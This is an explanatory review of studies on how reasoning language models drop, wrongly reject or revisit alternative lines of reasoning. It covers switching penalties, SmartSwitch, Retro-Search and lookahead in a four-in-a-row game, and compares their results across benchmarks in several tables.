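For some puzzles, a program can work out whether a line of reasoning could still have succeeded. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this kind of check to study 11,718 traces from Qwen3-8B on three tasks: the 24 puzzle, which they call the 24 Game; ZebraLogic, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house; and PlanBench, in which the solver plans a series of actions, such as restacking blocks.

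A language model labels what each step of the trace does, for example deriving a result, opening a hypothesis or rejecting one. An ordinary program then builds the tree and calculates whether a correct solution is still reachable from each node, so nobody has to guess how a thought would have continued. For the 24 Game, the program works through the arithmetic on the remaining numbers, and for PlanBench it runs a planner.

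Three of the events that the program detects concern dropped lines:

- Branch abandonment: the model leaves a hypothesis that can still lead to a correct solution, even if it returns later.
- False rejection: the model rules out such a hypothesis for a false reason.
- Deriving after pruning: the model draws a conclusion from a hypothesis that it has already rejected.

In one trace on the numbers 1, 7, 8 and 12, Qwen3-8B considered 12 × 2 and tried to make the 2 from 1 and 7. It computed 7 − 1 = 6 and soon switched to combining 8 and 12. But 12 × 2 would have worked, because 8 − 7 + 1 = 2. The program records this as an abandoned branch. More time on that branch would have helped only if the model had started using the 8 to make the 2.

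The events were common on all three tasks, but in different proportions:

| | ZebraLogic | 24 Game | PlanBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with a branch abandonment | 44% | 60% | 38% |
| Abandoned branches that the model returned to | 43% | 71% | 22% |
| Traces with a false rejection | 20% | 11% | 52% |
| Falsely rejected branches that the model returned to | 21% | 18% | 1.5% |
| Traces with deriving after pruning | 48% | 82% | 41% |

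On every task, Qwen3-8B returned far more often to branches it had left without rejecting than to branches it had wrongly rejected. Wrong rejections were usually final, and on PlanBench, where they were most frequent, the model almost never reconsidered them.

Correct rejections did not always hold. When Qwen3-8B derived something from a rejected branch, that branch really was hopeless in 78% of cases on the 24 Game and 91% on ZebraLogic. It seldom announced that it was reopening the branch. (On PlanBench, the researchers count only repeats of correctly rejected steps, so the 41% there is not directly comparable.)

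Models abandoned many branches soon after starting them. In 67% of abandonments on ZebraLogic, 53% on the 24 Game and 41% on PlanBench, the model left a node that had no child nodes. These cases are the closest to an alternative that a model names but never develops.

#### What the 6.9% means

On the 24 Game, every abandoned branch was sound, because a branch counts as abandoned only if a solution is still reachable from it. Of these branches, 6.9% contained the solution that the model found in the same trace. For the rest, the model found its solution elsewhere or found none. A 24 puzzle often has several solutions, so a model can leave one sound branch and succeed in another.

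In 23% of cases on ZebraLogic, where each puzzle has a unique solution, the model's final answer depended on the node it had abandoned. The share was 7% on PlanBench and 4% on the 24 Game.

#### Whether abandonment went with wrong answers

Li and colleagues also compared attempts at the same problem, which Wang and colleagues' averages do not do. Qwen3-8B answered 785 of the problems correctly in some attempts and incorrectly in others. On these problems, attempts that abandoned a branch had 0.83 times the odds of being wrong compared with attempts that did not (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.02), so there is no sign that abandoning sound branches made wrong answers more likely. When the researchers instead compared traces of equal length across problems, abandonment was associated with wrong answers on PlanBench and with correct answers on the 24 Game.

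Abandoning sound branches did slow the model down. After leaving one, it typically spent 21% of the trace's tokens elsewhere before returning or finishing. When it had wrongly rejected the branch, that figure was 37.5%.

The comparison of right and wrong answers leaves out traces that hit the token limit, which made up 27% of attempts on ZebraLogic. In those traces, 58% of tokens went into branches that could not lead to a solution, compared with 25% in traces that finished. The other two tasks had a smaller gap in the same direction. In the unfinished traces, the model may have stayed with bad lines too long, which is roughly the opposite of underthinking.

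The model sometimes dropped an alternative it had already completed. Of the traces that ended in a wrong answer or hit the limit, 17.7% contained a complete, correct solution at some point. The share was 31% on the 24 Game, where most of these traces went on to give a wrong answer.

#### How far to trust the labels

Four language researchers read 45 of the places where the program had flagged an abandonment, including a few abandoned subgoals. They reached a decision on 44 and confirmed only 14, or 32%. They may have missed some real cases, because the text of a trace rarely shows whether a branch could still succeed. When they were undecided and then saw the program's calculation, they usually agreed with it. But the language model that labels the steps also makes mistakes, and one wrong label can place a step on the wrong branch. The shares of traces with an abandonment are therefore probably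 too high.

### Why the studies give such different impressions

The figures so far range from 6.9% to over 70%, mainly because they are shares of different things:

| Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Wrong answers with at least one thought that a judge could finish | Over 70% |
| Li and colleagues | All traces with at least one branch abandonment | 47% |
| Li and colleagues | Switches at words like "alternatively" that left a branch with a reachable solution | 50% |
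| *SteadyThought* | Thoughts that the same model could finish correctly | 11.6–13.8% |
| Li and colleagues | Abandoned branches on the 24 Game that held the model's own solution | 6.9% |

Wang and colleagues' figure is most comparable to the 47%, since both count responses with at least one sound dropped line of reasoning. The remaining gap has several possible causes. Wang and colleagues looked only at wrong answers, which are longer and so have more chances to include a dropped line. They also used different models and problems, and their judges probably approved some thoughts by mistake.

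The studies also define a sound alternative differently. Li and colleagues count an alternative as sound if a solution exists anywhere further down the branch. Wang and colleagues required that a judge that knew the answer find a solution from it. *SteadyThought* required the model that dropped the thought to find the solution itself. The idea of making 24 from 12 × 2 passes the first test and would probably pass the second, but Qwen3-8B might have kept overlooking the 8 and failed the third. The same-model test is the most relevant to whether a model should have persisted, and experiments that penalize switching test persistence directly.

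The best available estimate is that when a model writes "alternatively", the branch it leaves can no longer lead to a solution 50% of the time, so leaving is right. The share was 58% on ZebraLogic, 51% on PlanBench and 47% on the 24 Game. The other switches were not necessarily mistakes. Every 24 puzzle in the study is solvable, so a model that has barely started nearly always leaves a position that could still lead to a solution. Only 3.3% of the switches met Li and colleagues' full criteria for abandoning a branch or subgoal.

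### Returning to the same ideas

A switch may also lead back to something the model has already considered. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (April 2025) describes R1's traces as one long first attempt followed by a series of reconsiderations. Its researchers labelled 400 traces with the help of GPT-4o, 100 from each of four tasks. In the long reconsiderations, R1 usually followed a new approach through to a result. In the short ones, it either brought up a new approach and dropped it, or rechecked one it had already examined, sometimes several times. The researchers call this rechecking "rumination".

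In one trace, R1 counted the ways to seat eight people at a round table if three friends must sit together. It first treated the friends as a single block and got 720, which is correct. It then tried fixing one friend's seat, got 240 and started comparing the two results. It was still returning to the 240 in the thirteenth round. In the eighteenth, it proposed a new formula and dropped it within a line, and in the twentieth it reached 480 by another route. The dropped formula is an unexplored alternative, but dropping it did no damage because R1 had already found the right answer, which it kept reconsidering.

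Rumination, measured by how often five-word sequences recurred in a trace, increased with the level of the mathematics problem, while the variety of words fell. Harder problems also lead to longer traces, so length may explain part of the rise in repetition.

Li and colleagues' trees include returns that were more clearly wasteful. On the 24 Game, the median wrong trace went back ten times to a region from which no solution was reachable, compared with twice for the median correct trace. On PlanBench, the medians were ten for wrong traces and four for correct ones. Most of these returns were to regions that Qwen3-8B had never explicitly ruled out, and the first step there was usually new work. A model that leaves a line of reasoning without assessing it may therefore work on it again later, even though it can't lead to a solution.

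#### Backtracking bursts

In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) studied when models reconsider. Their main collection, from May 2026, holds 6,000 Qwen3-8B traces, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems. They had the same model, with its reasoning mode off, rate each line of a trace for backtracking. They define backtracking broadly, as retracting a conclusion, revisiting an assumption, redoing a derivation or giving up one approach for another. A burst is two or more such events, with each new one starting no more than 500 words after the previous one started.

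Counting events rated 50 or higher out of 100, the average number of bursts per trace was:

| Problems | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1.21 | 3.99 |
| AIME 2025 | 1.42 | 3.36 |

At this threshold, about four in five correct traces contained at least one backtracking event, so backtracking alone was not a sign of failure. The first event tended to come earlier in correct traces than in wrong ones. On the 2024 problems, it came after about 2,500 words in the median correct trace and 3,500 in the median wrong one. Correct and wrong traces differed most near the end. In the last twentieth, just under 2% of lines in correct traces were backtracking events, compared with nearly 10% in wrong traces.

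Length accounts for much of the gap in the number of bursts. On the 2024 problems, the median wrong trace was 2.6 times as long as the median correct one, while wrong traces had 3.3 times as many bursts. The late difference is harder to explain by length, because the researchers compared traces at the same relative position. But a model that has found a convincing answer will stop reconsidering and write it up, so the late bursts may result from being stuck rather than cause the error. The averages also combine easy and hard problems, and the researchers had no human labels to check the model's ratings against.

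The researchers repeated the count of bursts with Phi-4-reasoning and Qwen3.5-9B, and on GPQA-Diamond and a large set of olympiad problems. Wrong traces had more bursts than correct ones for every combination of model and dataset. The gap was smallest for Qwen3-8B on GPQA-Diamond, with 0.66 bursts in correct traces and 0.89 in wrong ones. An event can be as small as redoing one calculation, so a burst need not involve a dropped alternative.

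### Frequency by difficulty, model and task

Models switch more on harder problems of the same kind, but difficulty doesn't explain all the differences between test sets. In Wang and colleagues' larger run, QwQ-32B-Preview used 12.6 switching words per response on the hardest MATH-500 problems, 16.1 on the 2024 AIME and 21.1 on GPQA-Diamond. It also used them most frequently on GPQA, about once every 360 tokens compared with once every 460 on the AIME. Yet it solved 58% of the GPQA questions and only 38% of the AIME problems. Part of the reason may be that GPQA is multiple-choice, so each question supplies rival answers to consider.

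More accurate models do not consistently switch less. On the AIME, R1 was more accurate than a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it, but it used more switching words per response (13.8 versus 8.2). QwQ was the least accurate of the three and switched most. All three models are from early 2025 or before.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of size more directly by comparing Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters on the same problems. False rejections per step fell from the 1.7 to the 8 billion parameter model, and deriving after pruning fell with each increase in size. Branch abandonment showed no clear change. Larger models in this family thus seem better at avoiding wrong rejections and at sticking to the rejections they make, but no better at staying with a branch that could still work.

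Most of the detailed measurements come from Qwen and DeepSeek models, so they may not apply even to other open models, let alone to the strongest systems of late 2026. In a preliminary comparison on mathematics, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* found that Qwen3 reasons much like R1, while OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss reasons very differently.

How often a model drops alternatives also depends on the task. On the 24 Game, Qwen3-8B switched lines of reasoning about every 7 steps as it tried different combinations of the same four numbers. On ZebraLogic, it followed long chains of deductions and switched only about every 40 steps. On PlanBench, it mostly added one action after another and rarely branched, so it had fewer alternatives to drop. When it wrongly rejected one, though, it hardly ever went back to it.

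## Do models answer better when they follow alternatives through?

In most counts, switching is associated with wrong answers. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* compared 723,200 traces from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Traces that changed direction ended in a correct answer 2.57% of the time, and the rest did so 16.44% of the time. As with the earlier counts, the difficulty of the problems could explain the gap. Several groups have tried a better test, which is to make models finish their ideas and see whether their answers improve.

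### Penalizing switches

A language model chooses each token by giving every candidate a score and turning the scores into probabilities. In January 2025, Wang and colleagues lowered the scores of tokens that introduce a switch, such as "alternatively", near the start of each thought. If $z_{t,v}$ is the score of token $v$ at position $t$ and the current thought began at position $\Psi$, their thought-switching penalty changes the score to

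$$\hat z_{t,v} = \begin{cases} z_{t,v}-\alpha & \text{if } v \text{ is a switching token and } t<\Psi+\beta,\\ z_{t,v} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the penalty's strength and $\beta$ is its duration in tokens. The researchers tried a range of values with QwQ-32B-Preview on AIME problems from 2022 and 2023 and chose $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 600$. Subtracting 3 divides a token's odds by $e^3$, or about 20, so a 50% chance of writing "alternatively" becomes about 5%. After 600 tokens, the model can switch as freely as before.

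They used the same values in all later tests:

| Model | Test | Accuracy without and with the penalty | Switching words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | MATH-500, hardest level | 83.1% → 83.7% | 12.6 → 5.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | GPQA-Diamond | 57.6% → 59.1% | 21.1 → 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | AIME 2024 | 38.3% → 44.1% | 16.1 → 13.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 61.4% → 64.1% | 8.2 → 4.5 |
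| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | 73.8% → 74.8% | 13.8 → 5.7 |

R1's gain is only about 10 more correct responses out of 960, which could easily be chance. QwQ's gain on the AIME is harder to attribute to chance. Given 16 attempts at each problem, QwQ solved 74.0% of the problems at least once with the penalty and 62.7% without it, so the penalty seems to have helped it solve problems it otherwise couldn't.

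It is less clear that QwQ improved because it followed its ideas further. On GPQA, the penalty removed two-thirds of its switching words and raised accuracy by 1.5 points. On the AIME, it removed only about one in seven but raised accuracy by 5.8 points. QwQ's underthinking score on the AIME fell from 40.6 to 35.8, but the score counts correct responses as 0, so higher accuracy lowers it. Dividing the score by the share of wrong responses gives the average for those responses alone, which was about 66 without the penalty and 64 with it. In QwQ's wrong responses, nearly as much of the text came after the first correct thought with the penalty as without it.

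Wang and colleagues also tried sampling four responses from QwQ and keeping the shortest, without altering the model's reasoning. This raised accuracy on the AIME to 47.0% but took roughly four times as much computation.

Prompting R1 to complete every idea and not give up halfway did not improve its accuracy on the AIME, which fell from 73.8% to 72.4%. Its switching words fell only from 13.8 to 12.0 per response, and they came closer together. But the prompt was a poor test of persistence because it also asked for brief responses and a single line of thought.

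### Later tests of the penalty

Two other groups have tried the penalty on more models. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, used it on two small models distilled from R1. In October 2026, *SteadyThought* added two Qwen3 models from 2025. The results on AIME problems were mixed:

| Study | Model | AIME years | Without | With |
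|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2022–24 | 17.8% | 24.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2025 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2022–24 | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2025 | 43.3% | 33.3% |
| *SteadyThought* | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2024 | 27.5% | 30.4% |
| *SteadyThought* | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 2024 | 60.4% | 62.5% |
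| *SteadyThought* | Qwen3-8B | 2024 | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| *SteadyThought* | Qwen3-32B | 2024 | 67.1% | 67.5% |

Most of these differences are small. The drop from 43.3% to 33.3% is three problems out of 30, and Qwen3-8B's drop is nine responses out of 240. The original gain for QwQ has therefore not carried over reliably to other models, and none of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026.

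Suppressing such words more completely reduced accuracy more clearly. *SteadyThought* tested a method that makes words such as "wait" almost impossible to write. On the 2024 AIME, the method lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's accuracy from 60.4% to 49.2% and Qwen3-8B's from 62.1% to 55.8%, while Qwen3-32B's stayed at about 67%. The smaller models evidently needed some of the reconsideration that these words introduce.

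Zhang and colleagues' own method changes the model's internal activity. They looked for attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, whose activity differed between ordinary steps and steps containing words like "wait" or "alternatively". They then removed that signal after each step. On the 2025 AIME, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B improved from 50.0% to 56.7% while using 23% fewer tokens. Qwen3-30B stayed at 73.3% while using 9% fewer.

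In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved a problem in 17 steps. The model took 12 steps when Zhang and colleagues damped the signal and 45 when they amplified it. All three answers were correct, so many detours seem to make no difference to the answer. But damping the signal reduces both checks and new approaches, so this method can't show which of the two the model could skip.

*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that a penalty on overthinking may help in one setting but not in another. The penalty raised QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME problems from 76.7% to 81.1% and shortened its average trace from 15,300 tokens to 12,300. In a version of the same model compressed to four bits per parameter, the penalty also shortened the traces but lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.7%.

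### Sending a model back to a promising idea

Penalties apply equally to good and bad ideas, but *SmartSwitch*, from October 2025, intervenes only when the idea being abandoned looks good. A program scans the trace for phrases such as "alternatively" or "let me try another approach". When one appears, a process reward model (a model trained to score steps of reasoning) scores the thought that the reasoning model is leaving. If the score exceeds 0.7, the program deletes the switch, returns to the end of the old thought and inserts a prompt to explore it thoroughly. It does this at most three times per problem.

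On a geometry problem from the 2025 AIME, QwQ-32B suggested using the nine-point circle, which passes through the midpoints of a triangle's sides. It then wrote "alternatively", turned to coordinates and went through 126 thoughts before guessing 180 degrees. When the program sent it back to the nine-point circle idea, it reached the correct answer, 336 degrees, using about 30% fewer tokens.

The researchers also measured how often models switch early by counting thoughts shorter than 100 tokens, which they called the underthinking frequency. All six models they tested produced such thoughts on the 2024 AIME, and QwQ-32B produced the most. Among the models distilled from R1, the smallest had the highest count. The count rose with the difficulty of MATH-500 problems and was higher in wrong answers.

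However, a short thought isn't necessarily an abandoned one. In the invented trace on 4, 7, 8 and 8, the model adds the numbers to get 27 in a few words, but it finishes the thought and correctly moves on. A longer trace also has room for more short thoughts.

#### How reliable the gains are

SmartSwitch reports that QwQ-32B's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 79.5% to 86.7%, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score on the 2025 AIME rose from 30.0% to 53.3%. The gains were smaller on MATH-500, where the models already did well, at between 0.6 and 2.0 points.

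Persistence alone did not produce the gains. When the program sent R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B back at every switch, up to the same limit of three, accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell from 20.0% to 18.9%. When the reward model was used to decide when to intervene, accuracy rose to 36.7%. The size of the gain depended heavily on the reward model. With three others, accuracy was only 21.1% to 24.8%, though one of them had 72 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the one the researchers chose.

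The results on the 2024 AIME also depended on the exact threshold:

| Model | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.69 or 0.71 | No intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40.0% | 30.0% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 43.3% | 55.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 76.7% | 70.0% | 69.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 76.7% | 63.3% | 72.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 86.7% | 73.3% | 79.5% |

For all five models, accuracy peaks at a threshold of 0.70 and drops sharply on both sides. For three of them, the neighbouring thresholds give lower accuracy than no intervention. This may be partly because the scores lie close together. In two printed examples, the five scores that triggered an intervention ranged from 0.705 to 0.712. Because only one threshold works well, and the researchers compared thresholds on the test problems themselves, 0.70 may not work on new problems.

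The researchers describe SmartSwitch's scores as averages over 32 responses per problem. Yet all ten of its AIME scores in the main comparison are whole multiples of 1/30. A single attempt at 30 problems would produce such scores, but an average over 32 attempts rarely would. The geometry example shows that returning to a dropped idea can rescue an answer, but these figures are weak evidence of how often it does.

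### Training on paths the model did not take

Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Retro-Search*, revised a model's finished traces on 40,000 mathematics questions and used the results as training data. They went through the points where the model switched thoughts, in order. At each one, they had a model continue the old thought instead, forbidding switching words in the next step only. They generated two continuations and compared the better one with what the original model had written.

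A continuation scores 0 if its answer is wrong and $0.9^n$ if it reaches the right answer after $n$ further steps. A correct answer after 10 steps scores 0.35, and one after 20 steps scores 0.12. If the new continuation scores higher, it replaces the rest of the trace, and the search moves on to the next thought.

R1-Distill-Qwen-7B revised its own traces in this way and was then trained on them. Lu, Han and colleagues report that with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token, accuracy across seven mathematics tests rose from 64.5% to 69.5%, a relative improvement of 7.7%. With ordinary random sampling, accuracy fell from 71.0% to 70.6%. Responses became 31% shorter with greedy decoding and 21% shorter with random sampling.

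Revision also did more than select for brevity. When the researchers trained an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the shortest of eight responses to each question, it scored 54.6% under random sampling. It scored 55.8% when trained on revised traces and 55.4% when trained on unrevised ones, so the main benefit of revision was shorter length.

This is unsurprising because Lu, Han and colleagues revised only traces that already ended in the right answer. Continuing an earlier thought could therefore show that a switch had been unnecessary, but it could not correct a failed attempt. After revision, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's switching words fell from 85.9 to 32.7 per trace, which suggests that many switches in successful traces can be removed without harm.

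*SteadyThought* trains models to be selective about which thoughts they follow through. It takes the thoughts that a model was able to finish correctly and trains the model to prefer finishing them over the series of switches it originally wrote. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 64.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 67.1% to 73.8% for Qwen3-32B. Across four tests of mathematics and coding, the 8B model used 34.5% fewer tokens and the 32B model used 20.4% fewer.

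The researchers also checked whether this training made models persist with bad ideas. They gave each model a first thought that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had judged wrong and had the model continue from there. Qwen3-8B recovered in 26.6% of cases after training, compared with 23.5% before, and used about 30% fewer tokens. So training reduced switching without removing the ability to abandon a bad line of reasoning.

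It is less certain that being selective caused the gains in accuracy. An older method that reduces all switching through the model's internal activations brought Qwen3-32B to 73.3%, almost the same as *SteadyThought*, but it lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 58.8%. Reducing switching indiscriminately seems riskier for the smaller model.

### What random omissions cost

The strongest theoretical case for following alternatives through is the formula by Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli for a solver that overlooks branches. Let $q$ be the chance that the solver passes a fork without losing the way to a given solution. It then finds at least one of $m$ solutions at depth $d$ with probability

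$$1-(1-q^{d-1})^m.$$

With $q = 0.9$ and four solutions, the success rate is above 99% at depth 4, about 86% at depth 10 and about 18% at depth 30. A careless solver could therefore look almost perfect on a test of short problems.

The formula treats the four solutions as if the solver missed them independently, but if solutions share most of their path, the solver would miss them together. In the extreme case, four solutions are no better than one, and success at depth 10 drops to 39%.

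The formula is too pessimistic in another respect. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli describe a solver that sometimes omits one of the two branches at a fork, but a random omission would remove the branch leading to a given solution only half the time. The solver would then keep the branch it needs at each fork with probability 0.95. Success would still fall with depth, but much more slowly than the formula predicts, to 98% at depth 10 and 64% at depth 30.

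Two further assumptions matter more for real traces. The first is that the solver has enough budget to explore every branch it doesn't omit, and the second is that its omissions don't depend on how promising a branch is. The budget in the example is more than $d \times 2^d$ moves, or about 32 billion at depth 30. No reasoning trace is nearly that long, so on deep problems a model has to leave most branches unexplored.

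#### How models fail to search

The researchers found eight kinds of failure in traces from 2025 models:

| Group | Failure | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid exploration | Boundary violation | The model leaves the problem's limits, for example by using a number twice in the 24 puzzle |
| | Procedure omission | It skips part of the search or stops early |
| | Incorrect backtracking | It returns to the wrong earlier state |
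| Unnecessary exploration | State revisitation | It repeats an earlier attempt |
| | Infinite self-loop | It repeats the same steps until the budget runs out |
| Evaluation error | State staleness | It works from information that is out of date |
| | Execution error | It miscalculates or looks up the wrong item |
| | Unfaithful conclusion | Its final answer contradicts or leaves out what it found |

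Only procedure omission closely resembles what the solver in the formula does. Finishing more alternatives would not fix a wrong calculation, and it could prolong a loop. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli also noticed models abandoning promising paths midway, but they found this hard to define and detect, so they did not measure how often it happened.

The researchers measured how much of a search models complete by asking six models, including R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to list every distinct ordering of items when some items were identical. All six eventually listed a smaller share as the number of orderings grew, and the smaller models declined sooner. In this task, every valid ordering is part of the answer, so a model can't leave any out. A mathematics problem usually needs only one proof or one number, so a solver can ignore nearly every other path if it picks well.

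### Why informed pruning can work

Suppose a solver follows only one branch at each fork, but a quick assessment picks the right one 99% of the time. If the tree has a single solution and 29 forks on the way to it, the solver succeeds with probability $0.99^{29}$, or about 75%, after following one short path. A solver that picks at random would leave just as many alternatives unexplored and almost never succeed, so the number of unexplored alternatives doesn't show which solver is better.

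Small errors in the assessment still compound. If the same solver judges each fork with 95% accuracy, it succeeds only 23% of the time. It therefore makes sense to keep a second branch when the choice is close, or to return to one when the first fails. In Li and colleagues' study, Qwen3-8B often returned to branches it had left without rejecting, but seldom to those it had wrongly rejected, so it rarely corrected its worst pruning errors.

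Keeping more possibilities open has a cost of its own. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 models ambiguous requests that the user later clarified. A user might ask for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", for example, and then explain that it is for engineers analysing a failure, not for a board meeting. In one experiment, published in September 2026, the researchers varied how many readings of the request the model kept in mind:

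| Readings | Success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Success, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 22.6% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 5.0% |

Listing more readings helped Gemini 2.5 Pro complete the task but hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even Pro's best result was far below the 43.2% that models achieved in a separate comparison when they just worked from the dialogue, so listing readings at all may not have helped either model.

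Models seem to have trouble discarding wrong readings of a request. When they listed several readings without a way to discard any, their answers contained more traces of the wrong reading than under any other method in the comparison. In a smaller test, Lin and colleagues told the model after the clarification to drop its earlier assumptions and start again. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the traces of the wrong reading disappeared. These readings are hypotheses about what a user wants, so the result may not carry over to approaches to a mathematics problem.

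### When following through helps

Whether following an alternative through helps depends largely on whether the model has already found its answer. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) cut traces from six models every 256 tokens and sampled answers at each point. Early in a trace, further reasoning raised accuracy more often than it lowered it, but later it mostly left accuracy unchanged. A model that develops another alternative at that later stage is likely to use the tokens confirming the answer it already has.

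Stopping the trace early is still risky because it is hard to tell when that stage has begun. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested methods for this on gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-4B and found that most failed mainly by stopping before the model had a reliable answer. It also examined 14 traces in which accuracy dropped partway through and did not recover. The model visibly abandoned an earlier candidate in four of them and kept it in seven, while three were unclear. Abandoning an earlier candidate was therefore only one way for a trace to go wrong.

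On tasks that involve long calculations, much of the benefit of reasoning comes from abandoning an approach that has failed. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measured how often models still answered correctly after a detected failure in their reasoning. Reasoning models did so two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks that reward step-by-step computation. Ordinary models did so more often on LogiQA2, a logic test that the researchers class as pattern matching.

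Persistence can also mean trying something new. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026) tested two small models on finding things in images. Giving up or answering too early accounted for 75.1% of failures by Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and 85.4% by Gemma4-E4B. To address this, the researchers removed the failed attempt during training and forced the model to make another. A penalty on switching could hurt such a model because it needs to start more attempts.

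Whether a model should finish a line of reasoning depends on how likely the line is to yield a solution and how many more tokens it would take. If each line has probability $p$ of yielding a solution and takes $c$ more tokens to finish, the model spends about $c/p$ tokens per solution. Suppose, for illustration, that 12% of lines would yield a solution and that finishing one takes 600 tokens. A model that finished lines without assessing them first would spend about 5,000 tokens per solution. If it could pick out lines with a 50% chance, it would spend 1,200, plus the tokens used for the assessment. Finishing a line is therefore usually worthwhile only when it looks more promising than the others, the model is able to complete it, and the model doesn't already have a sound answer.

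## Does what a model writes about an alternative affect its answer?

Developing an alternative can help only if the model uses what it has written. The model might work through one in detail and then give the answer it would have given anyway. Researchers test this by changing the trace and seeing whether the answer changes. They delete passages, edit single steps, insert new text or, in a method called resampling, have the model write the continuation many times.

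### Search in four-in-a-row

A board game suits this kind of test because a reader can follow each candidate move through the trace by its coordinates. In May 2026, Chen and colleagues used a version of four-in-a-row in which two players take turns placing pieces on any empty cell of a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to line up four pieces wins. They expected the game to be rarer in training data than chess or Go, which would leave models less to remember. The 14 models with readable traces, all from 2025 or earlier, produced 9,696 traces, which GPT-5 converted into search trees.

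The models did not look ahead from most of the first moves they named. A human annotator transcribed 140 of the traces, ten from each model, and found 800 candidate first moves but only 186 replies by the opponent. Each reply belongs to one candidate, so at least 614 candidates, or 77%, had no lookahead. The trace may still contain a brief assessment of such a move, for instance that it blocks a row.

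The average maximum depth was 1.78 moves, counting both players' moves, and ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 across models. An earlier study of people playing the same game estimated their depth at 4 to 6 moves. That study had no traces, so it inferred depth by fitting a model of choice to their moves, which makes the two figures only roughly comparable.

Models that built larger trees won more games. Chen and colleagues used a regression to predict win rate from both breadth (the number of candidate first moves) and depth. Breadth was a significant predictor (coefficient 0.075, p = 0.0025), but depth was not (−0.015, p = 0.82). The regression can't rule out a modest benefit from depth, because it covers only 14 models, two of which are the same model at different effort settings, and breadth and depth tended to rise together.

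### Two rules for choosing a move

The researchers next compared rules for predicting which move a model would choose from its tree. All the rules use a heuristic $h(s)$, which scores a position $s$ by its visible patterns. The score rises when the player has pieces near the centre or unblocked rows of two or three, and falls when the opponent has them.

The full-tree rule assumes that each player picks the best available move. A leaf keeps its own score, so $V(s)=h(s)$. Every other position takes its value from the set $D(s)$ of positions directly below it:

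$$V(s)=\max_{c\in D(s)}V(c)\quad\text{or}\quad V(s)=\min_{c\in D(s)}V(c).$$

The maximum applies on the model's turn and the minimum on the opponent's. The myopic rule ignores everything after the first move and sets $V(s_i)=h(s_i)$, where $s_i$ is the position just after candidate $i$. Under either rule, the probability of choosing candidate $i$ is

$$P(s_i)=\frac{e^{V(s_i)}}{\sum_j e^{V(s_j)}}.$$

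Suppose candidate A leads to a position worth 3 and candidate B to one worth 2. The trace mentions a reply to A that leaves the model at −1 and a reply to B that leaves it at 1. The myopic rule compares 3 with 2 and gives A a probability of 73%, while the full-tree rule compares −1 with 1 and gives A a probability of 12%.

The myopic rule fitted better for all 13 models with enough data. On turns where the two rules disagreed, the myopic rule alone was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule alone 512 times. A third rule mixed the two, with a weight $\gamma$ on the deeper positions, and the best-fitting $\gamma$ was close to zero for every model. With a more general heuristic, $\gamma$ stayed at zero for ten models but was 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.21 and 0.44 for the two settings of GPT-OSS-120B, so these models may have made some use of deeper positions.

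Models may use their lookahead even if the full-tree rule fits their choices poorly. They might use it more crudely, for example to reject any move that allows an immediate loss. Models also develop some candidates further than others, which affects the scores. An undeveloped candidate keeps the score of the position just after the model's own move, while a developed one takes the score of the worst reply in the trace. The full-tree rule may therefore favour moves that the model barely examined. If models tend to develop the move they end up choosing, the rule will predict badly even when lookahead influenced the choice.

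### Deleting branches

Chen and colleagues therefore ran a direct test on three of the models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph of a trace by its role and by the candidate move it concerned. The researchers then deleted some of the paragraphs, ended the reasoning and made the tested model give its move immediately, in at most 64 tokens. They always removed the paragraphs that announced the final decision. Removing only those paragraphs changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns.

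The table shows how often the move changed when they also deleted a branch, with one figure for each model:

| Text deleted | Branch of the chosen move | Largest branch of an unchosen move |
|---|---|---|
| Whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Branch, except paragraphs that discuss only first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
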